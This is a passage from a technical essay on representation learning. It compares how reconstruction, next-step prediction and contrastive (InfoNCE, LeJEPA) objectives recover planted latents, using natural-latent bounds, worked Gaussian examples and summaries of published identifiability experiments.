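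An imperfect encoder gives an approximate version. Among all distributions that depend on $x_1$ only through $f(x_1)$, the best fit to the truth is $p(x_2 \mid f(x_1))$, and its average KL divergence from $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is exactly the mediation error. The mediation error is therefore at most the amount $\delta$ by which the loss exceeds $-I(X_1;X_2)$. With $\delta$ in bits, the first theorem becomes

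$$H(\Lambda' \mid r) \le \delta + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

In the clip with the constant lamp, the frames share one bit, the lamp's color. Suppose the encoder has a single output, $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, with a temperature of 0.5. Its excess loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.018$ nats, or 0.026 bits. From the loss alone, a researcher could conclude that at most 0.026 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain. A constant encoder reveals nothing about the lamp, and its excess loss is one full bit, so the bound guarantees nothing. At a temperature of 1, the $\pm 1$ encoder's excess loss is 0.18 bits, although the encoder still reveals the lamp perfectly. The score's limited range loosens the bound because a finite score can't assign zero probability to a mismatched pair.

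**Prediction of the full next-step distribution.** Let $X_1$ be everything observed so far and $X_2$ the next observation or token. An optimal predictor with log loss satisfies $p(x_2 \mid r) = p(x_2 \mid x_1)$, so $r$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the predictor isn't optimal, the amount by which its loss exceeds $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$ bounds the mediation error in the same way. The guarantee covers only information that the past shares with the next observation, and doesn't automatically extend to the rest of the future.

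**Narrow autoencoders.** If the lamp and paint both keep their colours throughout a clip while the ball stays still, both colours belong to the natural latent. In the earlier linear example, an autoencoder of width one kept only the lamp. Given this representation, two frames still share the paint colour, so the representation isn't a mediator and has lost part of the natural latent.

**Prediction with squared error.** Suppose a bulb is either steady or flickering for a whole clip, and its brightness is measured as a deviation from its average. A steady bulb is always at 0, while a flickering bulb is at $+1$ or $-1$, with an independent random sign in each frame. Each frame reveals the bulb's state, and the frames are independent given that state, so the state is an exact natural latent. But the mean of the next brightness is 0 in both cases, so a network that minimises squared error can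 always predict 0 and ignore the state. An optimal predictor with log loss must use the state.

If a latent predictor reaches zero loss, so that $P(f(X_1)) = f(X_2)$, the second representation can be computed from either frame alone. It is therefore redundant, and the natural latent determines it if one exists. This guarantee runs in the opposite direction from the one for mediators, because it limits what the representation may contain. In a clip where the lamp and the paint are both constant, an encoder that returns only one of them has zero loss, and so does a collapsed encoder. If the constraint that prevents collapse keeps the loss above zero, even the limit on content no longer holds. Xu's counterexamples show how a Gaussian penalty can then favour nuisance variables.

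An optimal InfoNCE encoder or log-loss predictor therefore contains at least the natural latent, while a zero-loss latent predictor contains at most the natural latent. The objective in the content-and-style theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues combines both requirements. Its alignment term makes the representation redundant, and its entropy term pushes the encoder to include as much of the redundant content as possible.

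### How much agreement the theorem predicts

When a natural latent exists, one can compute it from any representation that mediates between the parts. Two networks whose objectives require such a representation should therefore both retain the lamp in the clip where it stays constant, even if one objective is contrastive and the other is next-frame prediction.

The networks may still retain different additional latents. If the ball's position changes at random between frames, it belongs to no natural latent over two frames. A lossless autoencoder keeps it, but an InfoNCE encoder can drop it without increasing its loss. The networks may also represent the lamp differently. If the lamp and paint are both constant, the natural latent is the pair of colours, and any invertible relabelling of the pair is equally natural. The theorem does not single out a representation with one coordinate per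 colour, so it guarantees neither permutation nor linear identifiability.

The theorem makes no exact prediction for many of the worlds in the earlier proofs, because they satisfy the diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, which lets a partner fall anywhere among the latents. A redundant variable must have the same value in both partners, so if it could take more than one value, its value in one partner would rule out some regions for the other. Every exactly redundant variable is therefore constant under the diversity condition. A constant can mediate only if the partners are independent, and then the encoder can learn nothing from the pairs.

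The von Mises–Fisher world of Zimmermann and colleagues satisfies this condition, as does the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues for any correlation below 1. Neither world has an exact natural latent between partners, but an optimal encoder in either recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection. Exact natural latents occur in worlds where something stays fixed across the pair. In the world of von Kügelgen and colleagues, content is redundant by construction, and it is a natural latent if the second observation's style is independent of the first's, given the content. Their guarantee also allows any invertible relabelling.

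Approximate natural latents close part of this gap. Suppose a lamp switches with probability 0.05 between two frames. Its present colour has a redundancy error of 0.29 bits, so any mediator leaves at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about it, out of one bit. For paint that switches with probability 0.4, the bound is 0.97 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem therefore predicts the most agreement on latents that persist or appear in many places, and little on latents that change quickly.

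Wentworth and Lorell are cautious about convergence even for natural latents, saying that predictors with limited bandwidth will "often tend to" represent them. The limit matters because a mediator with unlimited capacity can keep the entire observation. But the limit must also leave enough capacity for the latent, as the width-one autoencoder shows. Their second argument, from redundancy, is that systems that must reason robustly even when individual inputs fail should tend to track variables that many inputs reveal.

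### The parts depend on the objective

The theorem takes the division into $X_1$ and $X_2$ as given, and different divisions can have different natural latents. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin but are otherwise placed at random. Each position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. We could instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. This description contains the same information, but the separation doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

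One answer is that physics supplies a preferred way to divide a system into parts. Nearby things interact directly and distant things only through whatever lies between them, so regions of space and moments in time are better parts than arbitrary mixtures of distant places. This is plausible for raw video but less decisive in general, because the centre of mass is also such a mixture, and physicists routinely use it as a variable.

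In machine learning, the objective often determines how the data are divided into parts. Next-step prediction separates the past from the next observation, masked reconstruction separates visible pixels from hidden ones, and contrastive learning separates the two members of a positive pair. If a researcher makes positive pairs by recolouring an image at random, the two members don't share the lamp colour, so it isn't part of the natural latent. It is part of the natural latent if the pairs are consecutive frames under a constant lamp. A camera smear that persists throughout the clip would be too, even if it is useless for later tasks. So two objectives may have different natural latents, even if every qualifying learner retains the natural latent for its own objective.

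Another problem arises when a concept depends on the arrangement of many parts. No single patch of fur shows whether an animal is a dog or a cat, so the species isn't redundant across small patches of one photograph. It may still be redundant across photographs of the same animal, or across patches large enough to show its shape. Whether the species is natural depends on the size of the parts, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose that size.

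### Information that a probe cannot read

Entropy measures whether one variable determines another, regardless of how hard the computation is. A one-way permutation is an invertible function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a representation contained a natural latent only in a form permuted this way, the theorem would still hold, but no practical program could recover the latent.

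In milder cases that matter for experiments, a representation determines a latent that a linear probe can't recover. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, whose signs agree under a red lamp and differ under a blue one. Together they determine the lamp colour exactly, but the best-fitting logistic regression gives each colour a probability of 50%, because neither number is informative on its own. A linear probe that performs at chance therefore doesn't refute the theorem, although it counts against the stronger expectation that learners represent the same latents in recognisably similar ways.

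### From the hypothesis to a test

*Natural Latents* contains theorems and one numerical example, but no experiments with trained networks. As evidence for convergence in practice, it notes that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain structures people can interpret, and that researchers can merge separately trained networks. It also cites work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that different networks converge on a shared model of reality.

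Shared data could explain much of this convergence. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras that record the light human eyes can see. Photographs and text therefore describe the same human-scale world. The networks trained on them are also biased toward simple, smooth functions, which might contribute to their agreement. Networks trained on data from a very different physical scale might agree less.

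Adding more kinds of data might produce broader agreement, but data from telescopes and medical scanners still reflect human instruments and interests. The natural latent theorems don't resolve this problem, because they assume agreement on the observations. With planted worlds, a researcher can separate some of the causes of agreement by changing the objective while keeping the data and architecture fixed, then changing the data in a separate experiment.

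The broad hypothesis is hard to refute without a standard for how similar two sets of latents must be, or how many learners must share them. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what would count as success or failure. A premature definition can be precise about the wrong thing, but experiments need some definition, and mediation and redundancy now provide one for a narrower claim.

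One possible test is to train a network directly for mediation. The network receives both parts and outputs $r$, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{med}} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid r) + \beta\, I(X_1, X_2;\, r).$$

The first term penalises any dependence that $r$ fails to explain. The second penalises the amount of information in $r$ and so discourages copying the observations. For the clip with a constant lamp and a ball whose side is random in each frame, one can calculate both terms by hand:

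| Representation | Unexplained dependence (bits) | Information kept (bits) | Loss at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lamp colour | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole first frame | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Both frames | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The lamp colour has the lowest loss for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the constant has the lowest loss because retaining the lamp colour adds more to the loss than it removes. A researcher could compare the latents that this network finds with those retained by networks trained on reconstruction, prediction and InfoNCE. Calculating the losses is easy here because the frames have only a few possible values. For images, the researcher would have to estimate both information terms from samples, and errors in those estimates could change which representation has the lowest loss.

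## A worked world in which three objectives keep three different latents

Information terms are hard to estimate from images, but they have exact formulas when the latents are Gaussian and the encoder is linear. The small world below meets both conditions, so we can find the best encoder for each objective by hand. It is an illustration, not a published experiment.

### One number for three latents

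Each frame consists of three numbers, the planted latents A, B and C. The encoder has nothing to unmix, so the only question is which latent it keeps when it compresses the frame. The latents are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each follows $z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + \text{noise}$, with just enough noise to keep its variance $v$ constant. The autocorrelation $\rho$ is the correlation between a latent's values in successive frames.

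| Latent | Variance $v$ | Autocorrelation $\rho$ | $\rho^2 v$ | Bits shared by successive frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.20 |

The encoder outputs one weighted sum, $y = w_A A + w_B B + w_C C$. Let $s_i = w_i^2 v_i / \sum_j w_j^2 v_j$ be the share of the variance of $y$ that comes from latent $i$. The three shares add up to 1, and with the best linear decoder the objectives depend only on them:

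$$\text{reconstruction error} = 14 - \sum_i s_i v_i, \qquad \text{prediction error} = 14 - \sum_i s_i\, \rho_i^2 v_i, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(y_t, y_{t+1}) = \sum_i s_i \rho_i .$$

The 14 is the total variance of a frame. Each sum is a weighted average, so it is largest when the latent with the highest value has all the weight. The best encoder therefore always keeps one pure latent.

Reconstruction keeps A, which gives an error of 5, compared with 10 for B and 13 for C. Next-step prediction under squared error keeps B, which gives an error of 13, compared with 13.19 for C and 14 for A. *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery* (Chen, Sidky and Ferguson, 2019) derives the prediction formula for two independent components. It likewise finds that a fast component with enough variance beats a slower one and that a blend is never optimal.

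The contrastive encoder keeps C. Its positive pairs are successive frames, and if the similarity score is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach falls as the mutual information between $y_t$ and $y_{t+1}$ rises. For Gaussians, the mutual information is $-\frac12 \log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, so only the correlation $\rho$ matters. In practice InfoNCE uses a very restricted family of scores, and *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) describes the resulting bound on mutual information as loose. With the plain product $y_t y_{t+1}$ as the score and unlimited negatives, the loss reflects only $\rho^2/2$ nats, which is 0.58 bits for C and 0.18 for B, so C still ranks above B.

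Engineers face the same problem with mobile phones. A phone near the boundary between two cells reaches both base stations, but each station also receives much stronger signals from phones nearby. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, point out that any method that ranks signals by energy discards the boundary phone's signal. The boundary phone resembles C, and the nearby phones resemble A.

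### Small changes that alter the choice

Small changes to B's variance or the prediction horizon would make the predictor keep C instead of B. If B's variance were 3 instead of 4, its $\rho^2 v$ would be 0.75, which is lower than C's. If the predictor had to predict two frames ahead, the autocorrelations would be 0.25 for B and 0.81 for C, giving $\rho^2 v$ values of 0.25 and 0.66.

Rescaling each latent to variance 1 also makes the predictor keep C. Every direction then has the same variance, so the reconstruction objective no longer determines which latent is kept. The contrastive encoder keeps C throughout.

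If ten pixels display C, while A and B still have one pixel each, all three objectives keep C. If only two pixels display C, one in each half of the frame, C is an exact natural latent between the halves, but reconstruction still keeps A. Which latent an autoencoder keeps can therefore depend more on how many pixels show it than on whether it is natural.

Rescaling doesn't always work for nonlinear encoders. Chen and colleagues simulated a particle that moves around two concentric rings and occasionally crosses from one to the other. Crossing was the slowest process, with a timescale of 104,565 steps, compared with 4,678 for movement around the rings. Even with rescaled inputs, a next-step predictor with a one-number bottleneck mostly learned the angle. The average position at any radius is the centre, so knowing the radius doesn't reduce the squared error. A network trained only to maximise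 autocorrelation recovered the radius.

They then tried a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, whose slowest motion is a change in a torsion angle $\phi$. The predictor learned a different angle, $\psi$, when they presented the data so that $\psi$ explained more variance, and learned $\phi$ when they presented the data so that $\phi$ did. The autocorrelation network found $\phi$ both times. The molecule and the objective were the same in both runs, so the mixing function alone changed what the predictor recovered.

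### Wider bottlenecks

At width two, reconstruction keeps A and B. Prediction keeps B and C, and its error falls to $14 - 1.81 = 12.19$. The contrastive encoder also keeps B and C, which together carry 1.41 bits of information shared across frames. At width one, prediction and contrast differed only in which of these two useful latents they dropped.

At width three, reconstruction keeps all three latents. Encoding A doesn't lower the predictive or contrastive loss, because A's present value carries no information about the next frame. A predictor can use its third number for A or for another copy of B without changing its loss. The same is true of a contrastive encoder with a flexible score. With the plain product score, however, including A raises the contrastive loss because it adds random similarity between unrelated frames.

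### Why the natural latent theorem is silent here

As in the earlier Gaussian world, the noise can move the next frame to any value, so only a constant can be computed exactly from either of two successive frames alone. A constant carries no information, so it can't account for the 1.41 bits the frames share. This world therefore has no exact natural latent across successive frames, and the exact theorem doesn't predict which latents the encoders should have in common.

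Two measures from information theory show how far the world is from having one. *Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the richest variable that each of two observations determines on its own. Karakasis and Saad note that it is zero for any Gaussian pair with a correlation strictly between $-1$ and 1. *Wyner's common information* is the least information a mediator can carry. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives it as $\frac12 \log \frac{1+|\rho|}{1-|\rho|}$, which is 0.79 bits for B and 2.12 for C. A redundant variable here therefore carries no information, while a mediator carries at least 2.92 bits.

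The approximate theorem does limit how much uncertainty a mediator can leave about the sign of C. The present frame determines that sign exactly, and the next frame leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty about it, so any mediator leaves at most 0.45 bits out of one. For the sign of B, the limit is 0.87 bits. These limits don't apply to the one-number encoders, because they aren't mediators. The predictor that keeps B, for example, leaves unexplained the 1.20 bits that the frames share through C.

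### The same world with a constant latent

Now let C keep one value throughout each clip, with variance 1 across clips, and let B take a fresh random value in every frame. C then has an autocorrelation of 1, and B has an autocorrelation of 0. C is an exact natural latent because it can be recovered exactly from any single frame and the frames are independent given C.

For A, B and C, $\rho^2 v$ is now 0, 0 and 1, so the predictor keeps C. The contrastive encoder also keeps C, as long as the negatives come from other clips. Negatives from the same clip would have the same C, so C would not help identify the true partner. Reconstruction does not depend on time, so a one-number autoencoder still keeps A.

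| World | Width | Reconstruction | Next-step prediction | Contrast (flexible score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | A | B | C |
| Original | 2 | A, B | B, C | B, C |
| Original | 3 | A, B, C | B, C (A optional) | B, C (A optional) |
| C constant, B random | 1 | A | C | C |
| C constant, B random | 2 | A, B | C (A or B optional) | C (A or B optional) |
| C constant, B random | 3 | A, B, C | C (A and B optional) | C (A and B optional) |

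The mutual information between the frames is now infinite, because they share a real number to unlimited precision. A contrastive loss can't measure this, because InfoNCE estimates saturate at $\log N$ for $N$ candidates (*When Does Text Inform?*, 2026), which is 8 bits for 256 candidates.

### What a fair comparison has to control

Bottleneck width matters most because it is the only factor that can make the latents kept by the three objectives partly overlap. Researchers should therefore report results over a range of widths.

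In the original world, the latents with the most variance are also the least predictable, so a single run can't show which property determined what an encoder kept. A better design varies the two properties independently, using four latents, one for each combination of variance (9 or 1) and autocorrelation (0.9 or 0). An encoder of width two trained for reconstruction should keep the two high-variance latents, while one trained for prediction or contrast should keep the two with autocorrelation 0.9. Pendharkar used a similar adjustment to change a latent's predictability without changing its relevance to a task.

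The learners should also receive the same pairs. An ordinary autoencoder receives single frames, so its failure to keep C could result from its data instead of its loss. Training it to compress two successive frames together tests this. The pair varies along six directions, two for each latent, with variances $v(1+\rho)$ and $v(1-\rho)$. These variances are 9, 9, 6, 2, 1.9 and 0.1. The direction with variance 1.9 is the sum of the two values of C, so even with the pairs, the autoencoder keeps nothing about C until its width reaches five. The time between frames and the source of the negatives should also be fixed, because either can change the result.

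All learners need the same encoder, and its flexibility affects what "width" means. A sufficiently irregular encoder could store A, B and C in one number by interleaving their decimal digits. A whitened nonlinear encoder can also use extra outputs for functions of a slow latent, as in the earlier case of unequal speeds. Here, six polynomials of C have correlations above B's 0.5, so B would first appear in the seventh output.

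The training budget matters because the predictor's errors for B and C differ by less than 2%. With a short run or a small sample, the predictor could keep either. Initialisation can also affect which latents a model recovers. *PEIRA* (2026), which introduces a training method of the same name, tested linear encoders on Gaussian pairs with known correlations. Self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of another copy of itself, recovered all four target directions when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.001. It recovered one at $10^{-5}$ and none at $10^{-6}$, even after 400,000 updates. The new method recovered all four at every scale. A latent may therefore be missing because the representation partially collapsed during training. The researcher can test this by checking the rank of the representation and repeating the run from several starting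 points.

Finally, recovery has to be measured separately for each latent. The three one-number encoders in the original world each have an $R^2$ of 1 for one latent and 0 for the others, so each has an average $R^2$ of one third. An MCC that counts only matched pairs gives each of them a perfect score. By either summary, the three objectives would seem to produce equally good representations, even though their encoders recover no latent in common.

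### Baselines and ceilings

A probe score is hard to interpret without knowing its value before training. Suppose an untrained one-number encoder weights A, B and C equally. Its $R^2$ is already 0.64 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.07 for C, because A varies most. An $R^2$ of 0.64 for A after training would be no evidence that the objective favours A. At width three, almost any random linear encoder is invertible and has an $R^2$ of 1 for every latent, so we can't infer anything about the objective from a perfect score.

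An identity baseline applies the probe directly to the observations. A high score means the task requires little unmixing. Zimmermann and colleagues used this baseline for ten latents on a sphere, mixed by a random neural network, and found an $R^2$ of 66.98%. A supervised encoder reached 99.71% and the contrastive encoder 99.42%, so the contrastive objective achieved nearly all of the supervised encoder's improvement over the baseline. In the three-latent world the identity baseline is 100%, because each frame contains the latents in plain form, so the example can't test whether an objective inverts a difficult mixing function.

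The supervised encoder provides a ceiling on how well a latent can be recovered. If an encoder trained on the true values of C can't recover C, the same failure in another encoder can't be attributed to its objective. The ceiling should be set separately for each latent, with an encoder trained on that latent alone. Because the frames are the latents, training a one-number encoder to predict A, B and C together under ordinary squared error is the same as training it to reconstruct the frames, and it keeps A.

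### Results that would count against each view

The four-latent design with a width of two provides a clear test of the identifiability view. If networks trained by reconstruction kept the two persistent latents, as the predictive and contrastive networks did, the objective would matter less than the calculations suggest. For a linear autoencoder, this result could only mean that training had missed the optimum. For deep networks, it would suggest that shared biases from the architecture and training procedure outweigh the difference between losses. A failure to recover latents would count against a specific theorem only if its assumptions held and the loss had reached its minimum.

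The strong form of the natural abstraction view already fails on paper at width one, but the original world has no natural latent for the encoders to agree on. The autoencoder in the world with a constant C is a better counterexample, because it can keep one latent and does not keep the natural one.

Wentworth and Lorell could reply that their expectation concerns systems that must predict some observations from others through a limited channel, which an autoencoder doesn't do. This narrower claim would be doubtful if deep networks trained to predict or contrast frames often kept something other than C, despite having enough width for C and an ordinary amount of training. The theorem rules this out for a near-optimal log-loss predictor or contrastive encoder, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets close enough to the optimum.

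An experiment that varies the autocorrelation of C in steps would test the narrower claim more directly. A mediator can leave at most 0.45 bits of uncertainty about the sign of C when the autocorrelation is 0.9, at most 0.15 bits when it is 0.99, and none when it is 1. If natural latents explain why learners agree, predictive and contrastive networks should agree on C more often as this bound falls, even when the variance of C and the network's width stay fixed. Agreement that depended on variance but barely changed with autocorrelation would count against this explanation.

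## Experiments that test each proof on worlds that meet or break its assumptions

The theorems assume the lowest possible loss and unlimited data, conditions that no training run meets exactly. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training gets close enough, and how much of a guarantee still holds when the world differs from the one in the proof. Researchers usually start with a world that meets every assumption, then break the assumptions one at a time.

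### Contrastive learning with mismatched pairs

The ten-latent world from the previous section meets the sphere theorem's assumptions about the latents and their partners. In that world, Zimmermann and colleagues' contrastive encoder averaged an $R^2$ of 99.42% over five runs, almost as high as the supervised encoder's.

They then generated pairs from distributions that the loss does not assume. The score was 99.86% when the steps between partners were normally distributed and 99.91% when they were Laplace-distributed, both slightly above the matched case. Changing the latents from uniform to normal or Laplace lowered the score a little, to between 98.13% and 99.02%. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for linear recovery but far from necessary, at least for mismatches of these kinds.

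The separation of individual latents was more fragile. This test used latents distributed uniformly in a box. Comparing the observations directly with the latents, without regression, gives an MCC of 46.55%, and a supervised encoder reaches 99.93%. The generalised normal distribution in the table has thinner tails than a normal distribution.

| Planted steps between partners | Steps the loss assumes | Encoder output | MCC |
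|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | Box | 98.62% |
| Normal | Normal | Box | 99.77% |
| Laplace | Laplace | Unbounded | 98.57% |
| Normal | Normal | Unbounded | 58.26% |
| Laplace | Normal | Unbounded | 59.67% |
| Normal | Generalised normal | Unbounded | 43.80% |

The theorem requires a bounded output space and a loss that matches a distribution with preferred axes, but in practice either one was enough. The last three rows have neither, and with normal steps in both the data and the loss, nothing fixes the encoder's axes. $R^2$ in these rows was still between 99.60% and 99.69%, so the encoders had lost almost no information.

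Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the latents more and more around one point while keeping the distribution of steps fixed. Linear recovery, measured by $R^2$, stayed high at first, then dropped sharply once the latents were more concentrated than the positive pairs.

For example, if a single latent's values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and partners differ by steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, two unrelated values typically lie 0.42 apart and partners only 0.05. If the latent's standard deviation shrinks to 0.03, unrelated values lie about 0.04 apart, closer than partners do. Similarity then no longer helps to pick out the true partner, so the encoder learns nothing from the loss.

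### Rendered scenes and driving video

On the rendered images of 3DIdent, an encoder with the right output space came close to the supervised score. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead used the usual version of InfoNCE, which places representations on a sphere, $R^2$ fell from 96.73% to 65.74%. The ten latents fill a box, and no map from a box to a sphere preserves all distances, because points on a straight line can't stay on a straight line.

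It fell further, to 45.51%, when Zimmermann and colleagues made the pairs by cropping and recolouring images instead of sampling nearby latents. This setting is the closest to everyday contrastive learning and has the lowest $R^2$. They attribute the drop to a greater mismatch between the pairs and the distribution that the loss assumes.

Experiments on KITTI Masks compare contrastive learners with SlowVAE, a reconstruction-based method that was the best earlier one on this dataset. The dataset consists of pedestrian silhouettes from driving video, so the changes between frames are natural. SlowVAE is a variational autoencoder whose temporal prior assumes that latents change between frames in Laplace-distributed steps. The contrastive learners used the same encoder architecture and training settings as SlowVAE. All the models below have unbounded outputs, and the scores are MCCs with standard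 deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Frames 0.05 s apart | Frames 0.15 s apart |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE (Laplace steps) | 66.1 ± 4.5% | 79.6 ± 5.8% |
| Contrastive, Laplace steps | 77.1 ± 1.0% | 79.4 ± 1.9% |
| Contrastive, normal steps | 58.3 ± 5.4% | 60.2 ± 8.7% |

With frames 0.15 seconds apart, reconstruction and contrastive learning perform about equally well when they make the same assumption about change, while the two contrastive learners differ by 19 points. This fits Mikulasch and Zenke's view that the assumed relation between partners matters more than the type of loss. But at 0.05 seconds, the contrastive learner scores 11 points higher than SlowVAE. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that SlowVAE's decoder was not expressive enough, which would be a limitation of that network rather than of reconstruction in general.

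### Pairs that change some latents more than others

The mismatches that Zimmermann and colleagues tried with synthetic pairs affected all ten latents equally, whereas cropping and recolouring affect some latents more than others. A tight crop changes an object's apparent position drastically, a slight blur changes its sharpness a little, and both may leave the object's identity unchanged.

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, gave each latent its own concentration $\Lambda_{ii}$, so that partners on the sphere have density proportional to

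$$e^{-(\tilde z - z)^\top \Lambda\, (\tilde z - z)} .$$

The larger $\Lambda_{ii}$ is, the closer latent $i$ stays to its old value. The AnInfoNCE loss measures similarity with a diagonal matrix $\hat\Lambda$ of the same form, which is trained along with the encoder. The optimal encoder provably recovers the latents up to rotations among those with equal $\Lambda_{ii}$, so no mixing remains if every $\Lambda_{ii}$ is different.

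In a world with ten latents, they set five concentrations to 5 and varied the other five. AnInfoNCE recovered all ten latents over a wide range of those values. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered the stable latents, but its $R^2$ for the variable ones was about zero. So a mismatch that barely reduces linear recovery when it applies to every latent can prevent the recovery of half of them when it applies unevenly. The result resembles the distortion that Zaliaduonis and colleagues analysed, in which shrinking the variable latents lowers the loss.

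The same happened when the mixing function was a decoder that draws handwritten digits. With concentrations spread evenly from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE reached an $R^2$ of 99.7% and InfoNCE 77.4%. Rusak and colleagues then moved to Causal 3DIdent, a set of rendered images with seven object classes and ten latents, and made pairs in two ways:

| Source of pairs | Loss | Class accuracy | Linear $R^2$ | Nonlinear $R^2$ |
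|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted latents | InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Planted latents | AnInfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Augmentations | InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Augmentations | AnInfoNCE | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

When trained on pairs generated from the planted latents, AnInfoNCE retained nearly all the latent information, but mostly in a nonlinear form that linear regression can't recover. On rendered images, the guarantee that information is retained held much better than the guarantee that it is encoded linearly. When the pairs came from augmentations, AnInfoNCE had a smaller advantage in recovering latents and made classification worse.

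The same trade-off appeared on photographs. Their true latents are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could detect which augmentations had altered an image, with chance at 50%. On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised average accuracy on this test from 57.7% to 80.5% but lowered class accuracy from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, class accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. Discarding the latents that augmentations change can help a classifier, so a model that recovers more latents may classify images less accurately.

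To find the cause, they returned to the digits and changed only the source of the pairs, keeping the encoder and training procedure fixed. Augmentations alone produced the trade-off. When they projected augmented digits into the latent space of a VAE, the partners did not follow a Gaussian, and some latents had two peaks. AnInfoNCE allows some latents to change more than others but still assumes a single peak, so it closes only part of the gap between the theory and common practice.

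### LeJEPA inside and outside a Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues first tested their theorem with two Gaussian latents and four mixing functions. One is a spiral that rotates each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, much like the twist that independence alone cannot rule out. Its output is a standard Gaussian, so the observations satisfy LeJEPA's distributional constraint before any training. Only the alignment term can undo the spiral, and the trained encoders did undo it, up to rotation.

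Recovery depended on the balance between the two terms. The best encoders in a search over 63 settings had an $R^2$ above 0.97. They used a weight of 0.001 or 0.005 on the Gaussian penalty and a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95 between partners. With equal weights on the two terms, the output looked Gaussian but carried no information about the latents, and $R^2$ was about zero. With a weight below 0.0001, the penalty was too weak to ensure recovery.

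The next experiment compared LeJEPA with two other objectives in the same Gaussian world, with 2 to 4,096 latents. The other objectives were VICReg, which constrains only the means, variances and correlations of the outputs, and the contrastive objective InfoNCE, with similarity $e^{-\lVert \hat z - \hat z'\rVert^2}$. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear regression on the observations and on each representation.

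| Latents | Observations | LeJEPA | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

LeJEPA and VICReg perform almost identically up to 2,048 latents. The proof implies this because it uses only the whitening part of the Gaussian constraint. Both fail at 4,096 latents because a batch of 256 observations is too small to estimate so many variances and correlations. With a batch of 1,024, LeJEPA's score returns to 0.999.

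From 64 latents upwards, the InfoNCE representation is worse than the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the fixed width of the similarity function, and a short calculation supports their explanation. With 64 latents and a correlation of 0.95, partners have a squared distance of about 6.4, and unrelated points have one of about 128. A partner's similarity is therefore larger than an unrelated point's by a factor of roughly $e^{122}$, so the loss is zero to machine precision and training stops. They expect that tuning the width for each dimension would restore recovery, but did not try it.

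**Other latent distributions.** Klindt and colleagues tested the converse theorem, that only Gaussian latents allow exact linear recovery, by varying the latent distribution from very heavy-tailed, through Laplace and Gaussian, to nearly uniform. Linear recovery peaked at the Gaussian for all three objectives and all four mixing functions. VICReg's recovery worsened quickly as the tails became heavier than Gaussian, whereas LeJEPA and InfoNCE recovered the latents well over a wider range. Constraining the whole output distribution can therefore help even when exact linear recovery is impossible. The difference between VICReg and the other two was largest for the spiral, whose observations contain no useful second-order information.

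**A robot arm.** A test with images used a simulated arm whose two joint angles are the latents. With Gaussian angles, LeJEPA reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 when the correlation between partners was 0.9 or more, but only 0.67 when it was 0.3. The theorem doesn't explain this decline, because the penalty for shifting variance from linear to quadratic terms is larger at 0.3 than at 0.9. Noisier pairs may make the optimum harder to reach. Optimisation was generally delicate, and about 36% of runs collapsed until the authors added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations.

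They then replaced the Gaussian angles with recordings of the arm under a trained controller. The renderer stayed the same, but recovery now depended on the time between partners:

| Frames between partners | Shoulder correlation | Wrist correlation | Shoulder $R^2$ | Wrist $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
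| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

When frames are two apart, the wrist angle changes about four times as fast as the shoulder angle, and the encoder doesn't recover it. The ratio is slightly above two at eight frames apart and slightly below two at sixteen. This resembles the earlier calculation for Gaussian latents, where an encoder drops a latent that changes more than twice as fast as the slowest one. But the recordings break several assumptions. The wrist angle is far from Gaussian, the shoulder can turn more than half a circle, and nearly identical frames carry little signal. The experiment can't attribute the encoder's failure to recover the wrist angle to any one of these.

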